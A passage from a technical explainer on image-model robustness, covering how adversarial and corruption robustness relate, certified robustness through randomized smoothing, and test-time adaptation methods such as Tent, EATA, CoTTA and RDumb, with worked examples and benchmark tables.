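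But the scores for individual corruptions changed a lot in both directions. In the network trained with projected gradient descent, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for low contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifted pictures. The table above shows much the same pattern. The two studies' averages differ mainly because eight of Ford and colleagues' 15 corruptions are kinds of noise or blur, while Laugros and colleagues used one of each among their ten. "Independent" is too strong a word for these results, because adversarial training helps with some corruptions and harms performance on others.

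In the other direction, Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten alterations and raised its average score on them to 0.97. Against attacks designed with full knowledge of the network, it still scored between 0.01 and 0.08, about the same as the ordinary network. These attacks could change every colour value by 0.5% to 5% of the brightness range, which in a 224 by 224 picture is a distance of roughly 2 to 19. A network whose nearest error had moved from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 would fail this test just as badly, so the experiment can't rule out the modest gains that Ford and colleagues found from training on noise.

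More recent work also finds that robustness to corruption and robustness to attacks don't always occur together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed one layer of an image model in steps. Accuracy fell on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, from 77.2% to 50.2% on the corrupted ones, while robustness to attacks was low throughout. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. These models handled ordinary corruptions best when their image component came from certain large-scale adversarial training, but the comparison was with other attack-resistant components, so it doesn't show an advantage over ordinary ones.

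### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove that no small change can alter an answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work builds on. It replaces the classifier's single answer with a vote:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each, and note the classifier's most common label.
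2. Make 100,000 more noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit p for the label's true share of the vote, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

and no change shorter than R can alter the outcome of the vote. This is the flat-boundary formula again, with p in place of 1 − m, but here the flat boundary is the worst case. Among all classifiers that give a label a share p of the vote, a change of length r does the most damage to one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. Even then, the label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The guarantee applies only to the vote. The underlying classifier may still have an error very close to the picture.

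Suppose s is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "coyote". The lower limit p is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29, and the radius is about 1.1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of size 1.0 could change ten pixels by 80 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

The number of copies limits the radius, by the same logic as the rule of three. If all 100,000 copies agree, up to 0.007% of the vote could still belong to other labels at 99.9% confidence, so the radius is 1.9. With 10,000 copies, it would be 1.6.

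Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that are labelled correctly with a radius at least as large as required. The table compares the 2019 ImageNet results with those of Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They used an image generator to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it, and trained the classifier on the cases that the generator cleaned up worst.

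| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 pictures, so each could be off by several points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Computing time remains the main obstacle to certification. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed for all 50,000 at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) that a tight result usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input. At 30 frames a second, even the lower number means 300,000 runs every second. They also note that certified accuracy drops sharply if the classifier has not been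 trained on noise.

Certificates that need fewer runs have other drawbacks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cut the total from 2,000 runs to 51 for a radius of 0.14, but the share of pictures that received a certificate fell from 70% to 56%. The guarantee holds only on average over many inputs, and it requires calibration pictures from the same source as those in use, a condition that a change of season could break. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using a network built so that its output can't change faster than its input. One run then gives a certificate that is certain rather than 99.9% likely. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1 and a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

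### Why the radius does not cover fog, blur or lost frames

Raising every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture by one brightness step out of 255 is a change of length 1.5. Nobody would notice it, yet it lies outside the radius of 1.1 in the coyote example. Fog that raised every value by 0.28, as in the earlier calculation for the coyote 10 metres away, would be a change of length 109. A blur that typically altered the values by 0.05 would be a change of length about 19.

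The vote may well survive all of these changes, but the certificate does not show whether it will. More noisy copies would not help. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some classifier has exactly the same vote shares around the original picture but a different winner after the change. To find out how the model handles fog, the owner must test it with fog. This is even more necessary for a smoothed classifier because it has usually been trained on noise, and such training made the CIFAR-10 network worse in fog.

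A certificate can be valid but useless when a camera loses frames. If the camera sends a black picture, nearly all the noisy copies may receive the same label. The method will then certify a large radius around a wrong answer, because it checks whether the answer is stable, not whether it is correct. If the system instead repeats the previous frame, the certificate applies to that earlier picture and doesn't cover anything that has since come into view, such as an animal.

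## Models that adapt to incoming data

A camera trap on a foggy hillside may take hundreds of pictures before the fog clears. With test-time adaptation, a classifier can use the earlier pictures to classify the later ones more accurately.

In 2020, Schneider and colleagues argued that ImageNet-C understates the robustness that many deployed systems could reach. In the usual test, a model classifies each picture separately, even after receiving thousands with the same corruption. But a medical scanner or a dirty factory camera degrades one picture after another in the same way. The researchers proposed reporting the adapted model's score alongside the frozen model's.

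Adaptation made a large difference for the networks of the time. Adapting ResNet-50 to all the pictures with a given corruption lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting to only eight pictures at a time gave an mCE of 65.0. Across 25 networks, the improvement was typically about ten points.

### Recomputing the mean and variance

Schneider and colleagues changed only the network's batch normalization layers. These layers convert each signal z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training pictures. The layers that follow were trained on values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fog shifts the signals, so the stored μ and σ no longer produce such values.

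The remedy is to estimate μ and σ again from the pictures now arriving. A small batch gives an unreliable estimate, so the method mixes it with the stored values:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

Here μ_s is the stored mean, μ_t is the mean over the n new pictures, and N is the weight of the stored mean, expressed as a number of pictures. The same formula applies to the variance σ².

Suppose a signal has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1.00 on clear pictures, but a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 0.25 on foggy ones. A value of 3.7 on a foggy picture is one standard deviation above the foggy mean, so the layer should turn it into 1.0.

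| Statistics used | Mean | Variance | 3.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| N = 16, with 16 new pictures | 2.60 | 0.625 | 1.39 |
| N = 16, with 64 new pictures | 2.96 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| New pictures only | 3.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With N set to 16, a single new picture lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. Without the stored values, the network needed about eight pictures to match its frozen version.

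The method depends on the pictures in a batch having the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruption types and severities, ResNet-50's error rate was 60.9% with adaptation and 61.1% without. No single mean and variance suits fog, noise and blur at once. The method also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 almost always gets wrong. The error rate stayed above 99%, which suggests that the network was relying on the wrong features in these photographs, a problem that rescaling can't correct.

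An owner who prefers to keep a model fixed can still use the statistics of incoming data as a warning. ResNet-50 made more errors the further these statistics moved from the stored ones. Within one type of corruption, this distance predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points on average. Predictions fitted on one type and applied to others in the same group were off by 5 to 15 points.

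### Tent: learning from the model's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a form of training that needs no labels. Their method, also called Tent, makes the model's predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability the model gives to label k. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one label and highest when it gives all labels the same probability. Wang and colleagues chose it because predictions with low entropy were more often right, and because stronger corruption raised it.

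For each batch, Tent goes through these steps:

1. Replace the stored means and variances with those of the batch.
2. Predict a label for every picture.
3. Calculate how the batch's average entropy would change if each normalization layer scaled or shifted its output slightly differently.
4. Adjust those scales and shifts a little in the direction that lowers the entropy, and go on to the next batch.

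Tent updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Each update comes after the prediction, so it affects only later batches.

A classifier with two labels and one adjustable shift, β, is enough to show an update. Let s be the classifier's score for "coyote" minus its score for "bobcat". The probability of "coyote" is then p = 1/(1 + e^−(s+β)), and lowering the entropy by one step of size η gives

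β_new = β + η · (s + β) · p(1 − p)

If β starts at 0 and a picture has s = 0.405, the probability p of "coyote" is 60% and the entropy is 0.673. One step with η = 1 raises β to 0.097 and p to 62%, and lowers the entropy to 0.663. Real steps are much smaller. Wang and colleagues used η = 0.00025 on ImageNet.

This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so if the picture actually shows a bobcat, the update is the same and the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The new β also applies to every later picture. A bobcat that the model would have labelled correctly, with a probability of 51%, is now labelled a coyote, also at 51%.

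A varied batch provides some protection. If the batch had also contained a picture with a 60% probability of "bobcat", the two pictures would have pushed β equally hard in opposite directions, and it would have stayed at 0. But if five batches in a row contain only coyotes like the one above, β reaches 0.71, and the model labels a bobcat "coyote" with 58% probability when it would have labelled it "bobcat" with 60% probability at the start. The model has labelled every coyote correctly and with growing confidence, so nothing in its output reveals the problem.

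Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, demonstrated this failure on batches sorted by class. Entropy fell whether or not the model was improving. The model collapsed at two of the three step sizes they plotted, but only the accuracy showed this, and a user without labels can't measure accuracy.

Tent worked well on shuffled pictures. Its error rate on ImageNet-C, averaged over the severities, was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the frozen network got 40.8% of pictures wrong at severity 5. Recomputing the statistics reduced this to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so the entropy step contributed only a small part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also reported that adapting a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error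 rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Filtering out unreliable pictures

The picture in the example above, with a probability of 60%, is a poor basis for an update because the model's prediction is so uncertain. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, reports that the developers of the EATA method found that adapting to such high-entropy pictures can lower accuracy. EATA therefore updates the model only on pictures whose entropy is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would skip a picture with a 60% prediction (entropy 0.673) and use one with a 95% prediction (entropy 0.199).

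EATA also skips images that add little to those it recently learned from, and it penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most to the original model. Finding those parameters requires some images like the ones in the training set, and someone who bought the model may not have any.

SAR filters in the same way but adds protection against bad updates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes its aim as a flat area of the entropy surface. In symbols, SAR looks for

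min_θ max_ε H(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters and ε for any change to them no larger than ρ. It prefers parameters whose entropy stays low even after the worst small change, so that one misleading batch does less damage. SAR can also return to the original model if adaptation goes wrong.

Both methods depend on confidence being a good guide to accuracy on the corrupted pictures. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) reason in *WISE-ATTA* that many shifts make a model less confident without changing its answer, and that low entropy probably marks these mild cases. However, confident mistakes also pass the filter. They are more dangerous under severe corruption, where Ovadia and colleagues found that ResNet-50's confidence became a less reliable guide.

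### CoTTA's slow teacher

CoTTA, a method from 2022, uses two copies of the model. The teacher labels the incoming pictures, and the student trains on those labels. After each batch, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

teacher_new = m · teacher + (1 − m) · student

Because the teacher averages the student's parameters over time, a brief error in the student has little effect on it, but a lasting one does. If m is 0.999 and a misleading batch changes one of the student's parameters from 1.00 to 1.50, the teacher's value becomes 1.0005, and its next labels are almost unaffected. But if the student's value stays at 1.50 for 1,000 batches, the teacher's reaches about 1.32.

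Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, name two dangers in adapting to a long series of changing conditions. Errors accumulate because the model learns from its own noisy labels, and the model gradually forgets what it learned in training. CoTTA uses averaging to address the first problem. To limit forgetting, it also restores a few randomly chosen parameters to their original values at each step.

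### LAME: changing only the answers

LAME, a more cautious method from Boudiaf and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output probabilities one batch at a time. It tries to keep the corrected probabilities close to the originals while giving similar labels to images that the network represents similarly.

In simplified form, each step multiplies the probability of a label by e^a, where a is the average probability that similar pictures give to that label, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a foggy picture 45% for "coyote" and 55% for "bobcat", and gives three similar pictures 90% each for "coyote". The two values become 0.45 × e^0.9 = 1.11 and 0.55 × e^0.1 = 0.61, and rescaling them raises "coyote" to 65%. The method is well suited to frames that a camera trap takes a second apart.

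LAME carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so mistakes can't build up. Boudiaf and colleagues found that it needed about half the time and memory of methods that update the network. But it can't help if the batch contains no other picture of the same kind of animal, and it can spread an error if most of the similar pictures have the wrong label.

### The conventional test

Most published results for these methods come from much the same test on ImageNet-C:

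- The pictures have severity 5.
- The model receives one type of corruption at a time.
- The pictures are in random order, so that each batch contains many different objects.
- A batch has 64 pictures.
- The tester restores the original model before the next type of corruption.
- The next batch waits until the model has finished adapting, however long that takes.

Researchers vary some of these conditions. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) used batches of 64 for most methods and gave every method the images in the same order, because order affects the result. Many tests of CoTTA and its successors leave out the restoration.

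The conditions suit some methods better than others.

| Method | What it changes | What it depends on | Does the usual test provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | Means and variances | A shared corruption and a large enough batch | Yes |
| Tent | Also scales and shifts | Mostly correct confident answers and varied classes | Varied classes, yes |
| EATA and SAR | Also scales and shifts | Low entropy as a sign of a correct answer | Less so at severity 5 |
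| CoTTA | A whole second copy of the model | Errors that average out over time, and time to run both copies | Unlimited time, yes |
| LAME | Output probabilities only | Several pictures of the same class in a batch | Rarely |

Severity 5 also leaves the most room for improvement, since the frozen ResNet-50 starts at only 18% accuracy. A gain measured there doesn't show how much adaptation would help in light mist. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on ImageNet-C and found that time limits alone can change which method is best.

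### Choosing the settings without labels

Every method that updates a network has settings, such as the step size and the entropy threshold. Developers of ordinary models choose them by measuring accuracy on labelled examples, but a deployed system has no labels for the pictures it is adapting to. Yet many papers on adaptation list their final settings without explaining how those were chosen.

Zhao and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the results depend strongly on these choices. Their own comparison used the test labels to find each method's best settings, so it measures what a method could achieve with ideal tuning, which users can't do in practice.

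Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much accuracy was lost when labels were unavailable. They tested seven methods on five datasets, with batches of ten pictures. For most methods, they tried eight combinations of step size and momentum (the share of the previous update that carries over into the next). They tried eight further combinations for EATA and SAR, which have more settings.

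They then chose among the combinations using several methods that need no test labels. In one, they picked the adapted model that still did best on labelled clean pictures. In another, they copied the best settings from a different corrupted dataset. They also tried picking the model with the lowest entropy, the one whose predictions were most consistent across altered copies of the same picture, and the one whose internal features formed the tightest groups.

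The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the frozen ResNet-50 scored 18.0%. MEMO, in the last column, adapts the model to several altered copies of one image, then restores the model to its original state.

| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| 100 test labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 28.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
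| Another corrupted dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| Consistent answers | 29.8% | 23.4% | 31.2% | 24.4% |
| Tight groups | 28.0% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 22.6% |

EATA was almost five points better than Tent when settings were chosen with full access to the labels, but 16 points worse than Tent, and worse than the frozen model, when settings were copied from another dataset. Some of EATA's advantage in the top row may come from having 16 combinations of settings to choose from, compared with Tent's eight, because the best of more attempts tends to score higher.

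Choosing the model with the lowest entropy worked very badly for the three methods that also minimize entropy during adaptation. A model that labels every picture "coyote" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so this rule selects models that have failed. MEMO was the least sensitive to its settings because it resets the model for every picture, but it was about ten times slower than the others. It also alters its copies of each picture in ways that resemble some of ImageNet-C's corruptions, which may inflate its scores.

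LAME, which needed no such search, scored 17.7%, slightly below the frozen model. In a batch of ten shuffled pictures from 1,000 categories, the chance that at least two share a category is under 5%, so LAME rarely had the same-category pictures it relies on.

Using a hundred labelled pictures to choose the settings recovered most of the lost accuracy. The result was usually within about one point of the best settings' accuracy, though for EATA on ImageNet-C the gap was almost four points. Most camera owners could label that many pictures.

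Adaptation may not improve results even with the best settings. On DomainNet-126, which includes pictures in other visual styles, Tent scored 52.2% with settings chosen using the test labels, while the frozen model scored 54.7%. On a set of newly collected, uncorrupted photographs, EATA's best result was 0.2 points above the frozen model's.

Boudiaf and colleagues had found even larger losses when they tuned Tent in one of 12 scenarios and tested it in the others. The wrong settings lowered accuracy by up to 66 points. With the single choice of settings that worked best on average, the existing methods did no better than the frozen model.

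*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing all settings on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions and keeping them fixed for other datasets. It also found that properly tuned simple methods can match sophisticated ones. If a new method beats an untuned version of Tent, the difference in tuning may therefore explain the result.

### Questions, answers and brain recordings

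Far fewer tests cover other kinds of data. *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports strong improvements for models that answer questions about a text. It also lists two obstacles: updating a large language model during use takes a lot of computation, and nobody can tune the settings on data that hasn't arrived.

*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, April 2026) reports much worse results. The experiment used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes. Four foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many recordings, had to detect seizures, identify abnormal recordings, classify events and recognise sleep stages in data from five datasets. Every test used new patients, and some also used new hospitals or electrodes placed in the ear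 instead of on the scalp.

Lee and colleagues compared the frozen models with three adaptation methods, Tent (described above), SHOT and T3A. SHOT first goes through all the test recordings, then retrains the part of the network that extracts features, with a penalty for giving everything the same label. T3A leaves the network frozen and builds a template for each class by averaging the features of recordings that the model has confidently assigned to it. They kept the methods' default settings because tuning them for each dataset would have required the labels they were withholding.

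Three methods, four models, five datasets and three measures of performance gave 180 comparisons. Adaptation improved performance by a statistically significant amount in 17 of them and reduced it by a statistically significant amount in 128. T3A accounted for 13 of the 17 improvements.

The table shows the results for telling normal from abnormal recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

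| Model | Frozen | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 74.9% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
| TFM-Tokenizer | 76.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| REVE-Base | 80.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% | 78.7% |
| REVE-Large | 81.0% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 80.7% |

These recordings came from a collection used to pretrain the models, so this was one of the easier tests. Tent still reduced CBraMod to chance level. CBraMod's score dropped less on the ear recordings, but it had scored only 23.8% there without Tent, on a six-class task.

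T3A helped most in seizure detection, where it raised REVE-Base's score from 55.2% to 74.1%. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks seizures above other recordings, rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. T3A probably shifted the model's threshold for reporting a seizure without making it much better at recognising one. A hospital with some labelled recordings could have adjusted that threshold directly.

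Lee and colleagues suspect that Tent and SHOT disturbed what the models had learned in pretraining, but they didn't test this. Tent's step size may also have contributed, since it was 0.001, four times the value that Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet. A smaller step might have done less damage, but a hospital without labelled recordings would have had no direct way to find the right one. The experiment tested changes of patient, dataset and device, not added noise, so it doesn't show how the methods would handle a loose electrode. It also didn't include methods designed specifically for EEG.

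### Large pretrained models

Schneider and colleagues had already found that recomputing statistics stopped helping in large pretrained models. Adaptation lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, adaptation barely changed the mCE, from 51.7 to 51.6. For a larger version, it worsened the mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. The pretraining data probably included similar corruptions.

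Vision transformers, now the most common kind of large image model, usually normalize each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to recompute. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, adapting all the parameters works best for vision transformers, while adapting only the normalization layers works best for networks like ResNet-50. Adapting all the parameters takes more computation and can go wrong in more ways. The same paper recommends starting from the most robust model available for the task, because improving a weak model is of little use to someone who could replace it with a better one.

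Maharana, Mishra and colleagues list foundation models and black-box systems among directions for future research. Users can't access the parameters of a black-box system, such as a model that runs on its developer's servers, so they can't apply Tent, EATA, SAR or CoTTA to it. Even LAME needs the network's internal features to judge which pictures are similar.

Some recent methods use a few labels. In *WISE-ATTA*, a person occasionally labels one picture. The system requests a label when an unusually large share of the batch has low entropy, on the theory that a correction helps most then, and it selects the picture whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly averaged copy of the model. On one ImageNet variant, Huzaifa and colleagues reached an average error of 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that needed one label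 per batch. With batches of 64, a person labels no more than one picture in 128. This would add little work to the monthly visit of the biologist with a camera trap, but the labels would arrive weeks after the system requested them.

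## When the stream is long, ordered, contaminated or fast

The standard test of adaptation shuffles the images, resets the model before each new corruption, includes only kinds of objects the model was trained to recognize, and pauses the stream while the model adapts. Real streams rarely meet all four conditions. Most studies drop one condition at a time, which at least shows how each one affects the published results.

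### Pictures that arrive in order

Consecutive inputs often show the same thing. A camera trap takes several frames of one coyote, and a car on a motorway passes mostly other cars. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this harms an adapting model.

One problem is with the batch statistics. Suppose a signal inside the network averages 3 for coyotes and 1 for bobcats. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 2. The normalization layer subtracts this mean, so the signal then averages +1 for coyotes and −1 for bobcats. If the batch contains only coyotes, the mean is 3 and the signal averages 0 after the subtraction. The subtraction should remove the effect of fog, but here it also removes the evidence that the animal is a coyote. The other problem is that a run of coyotes biases the training step towards "coyote", as in the earlier example with two labels.

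Gong and colleagues tested the same methods on shuffled and ordered versions of CIFAR-10-C. The best earlier method was CoTTA on the shuffled images, with an error rate of 17.8%, and LAME on the ordered ones, with about 36%. Their own method, NOTE, had an error rate of 17.6% on the shuffled images and 21.1% on the ordered ones.

NOTE normalizes each picture separately and departs from the stored statistics only when the picture differs from them by more than chance would explain. The mean it uses is

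μ = μ_s + ψ(m − μ_s)

where μ_s is the stored mean, m is the signal's mean within the picture, and ψ moves the difference towards zero by 4σ_s/√L, stopping at zero. Here σ_s is the stored standard deviation and L is the number of positions in the picture at which the network computes the signal. With μ_s = 2.0, σ_s = 1.0 and L = 64, the allowance is 0.5. A picture with a mean of 2.4 keeps the stored value of 2.0, while a foggy one with a mean of 3.2 gets 2.7.

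NOTE trains the model on a memory of 64 pictures instead of the latest batch. When the memory is full and a picture arrives from a class that isn't already the most common there, the new picture replaces a random one from the most common class. A hundred coyotes in a row therefore can't fill the memory, provided the model classifies them as coyotes. A practical drawback is that NOTE's special normalization layers have to be in the network during its original training, so someone who bought a finished model can't simply add them.

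Order matters less in some tests. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared shuffled and class-ordered streams of ImageNet-C pictures. EATA's accuracy was 47.8% on the shuffled streams and 47.5% on the ordered ones, and most other methods changed just as little. This may be because a batch of 64 pictures drawn from 1,000 classes can be heavily skewed and still contain many different objects. A camera trap that records ten species is closer to CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, so order may matter more there.

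The kind of order also matters. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) arranged pictures from easy to hard and from hard to easy, measuring difficulty by the frozen model's entropy. Across four methods and two datasets, no method's accuracy varied by more than two points. Arranging the pictures by class can change which method is most accurate. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026), a method called BATCLIP was the most accurate on random batches, but the paper's own method, TADD, was the most accurate by a wide margin when each batch came from a single class.

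### Streams that run for days

Errors in an adapting model can build up so slowly that a short test ends before they show. The usual long test joined ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, all at severity 5, into one stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, considered this too short. They also objected that some corruptions are much harder than others, so accuracy jumps for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Their third objection was that the stream switches abruptly from one corruption to the next, whereas dust builds up on a lens gradually.

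Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), mixes two corruptions in every picture. To build a stream, they

1. set each corruption's severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25, and measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 pictures for every combination;
2. started with one corruption, such as fog, at the severity that brought this accuracy closest to a target;
3. weakened the fog or strengthened the next corruption, such as snow, by 0.25, whichever kept the accuracy closer to the target, and drew 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 pictures at each step;
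4. began the next transition once the fog had gone.

Targets of 34%, 17% and 2% define the easy, medium and hard versions. Each stream has 7.5 million pictures. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy over whole streams. ETA is EATA without its penalty on parameter changes.

| Method | 750,000-picture stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
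| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA looks like one of the best methods on the shorter stream, but it collapsed almost completely on the medium version of CCC. All seven existing methods that train the model collapsed in at least one setting, including CoTTA and EATA, which have safeguards against collapse. EATA did not collapse with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium version, below the frozen model's 42.0%. Recomputing the statistics for each batch never did worse than the frozen ResNet-50. This method carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so it cannot accumulate errors.

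RDumb adapts with ETA's objective but restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 pictures. This works because ETA's accuracy rises quickly and declines slowly. On ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 pictures, so RDumb needs roughly a fifth of each cycle to return to that level. The exact interval mattered little in the tuning experiments, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

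Resetting limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an improvement. On the hard version, RDumb lowered the accuracy of Swin, another transformer, from 9.3% to 8.0%. Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that could replace a fixed reset schedule. Training for confidence keeps enlarging the adjustable parameters, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

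How urgent the problem is depends on the device. A video camera running at 30 frames a second produces 7.5 million pictures in under three days. A camera trap that takes 300 pictures a day would need 68 years to produce that many, but 500 such traps feeding one model would need only 50 days.

### Deciding when to reset

A fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation in a long spell of fog, or come too late after a sudden change. Lim and colleagues reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few labels. For each batch, they average the model's raw scores over all the pictures, convert the averages into probabilities p_k, and compute

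C = Σ p_k ln p_k

C is entropy with its sign reversed, so with 1,000 labels it rises from −6.9 to 0 as the predictions concentrate on one label. On a hard CCC stream, the correlation between C and ETA's accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. The method, ASR, triggers a reset when C rises above its own moving average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to appear first, and restores more layers the further C has risen. A penalty on parameter changes helps recover some of what the reset erased.

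They added each kind of reset to ROID, a method that keeps mixing the original parameters back into the adapted model. With ResNet-50, accuracy was as follows.

| Method | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 batches | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Fixed resets slightly hurt ROID on the easier streams. They also hurt it on a hard stream where each corruption lasted for a randomly chosen 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches. On that stream, ROID scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with fixed resets and 21.6% with ASR. Both parts of ASR contributed to its result. On one hard stream, ASR scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when the resets followed a fixed schedule and 16.0% when every reset restored all the layers.

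When a pack of coyotes visits, the predictions also concentrate on one class, even if every label is right. If the visit lasts, the moving average rises and the resets stop. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm. When they lowered the threshold so that more of them occurred, accuracy improved, probably because the resets interrupted training on unbalanced batches.

They chose ASR's settings on 5% of one hard CCC stream, which may have helped it on the hard version, where it gained most. Published scores can also depend heavily on the implementation. For EATA with ResNet-50 on the hard version, they measured 0.8%, which is below the frozen model's score, while Press and colleagues had reported 8.7% for EATA.

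Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, watches for sudden changes in entropy instead. The rule is to reset when

|H − μ_H| / σ_H > 2.5

where H is the current entropy and μ_H and σ_H are its recent mean and standard deviation. Over nine medium CCC streams, each cut to a million pictures, this raised RDumb's average accuracy from 41.6% to 44.2%. Most of the gain came where the corruption changed fastest (43.1% against 37.4%). With the slowest changes the difference was half a point. The threshold of 2.5 was the best of three values on the same benchmark, at 44.2% against 43.5% and 42.8% for the others, so part of the improvement may be due to tuning.

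### Pictures that do not belong

Wind-blown grass, hikers and cows can all trigger a camera trap. If the model has labels only for wild animals, none of them fits these pictures, but an adapting model learns from the pictures anyway. *SoTTA* (2023) measured the harm by mixing the 10,000 pictures of each CIFAR-10-C corruption with 10,000 irrelevant ones, which were photographs of other kinds of objects, handwritten digits, or random coloured pixels. The table gives accuracy on the relevant pictures alone.

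| Method | Nothing added | Other objects | Digits | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Recomputed statistics | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 52.1% |
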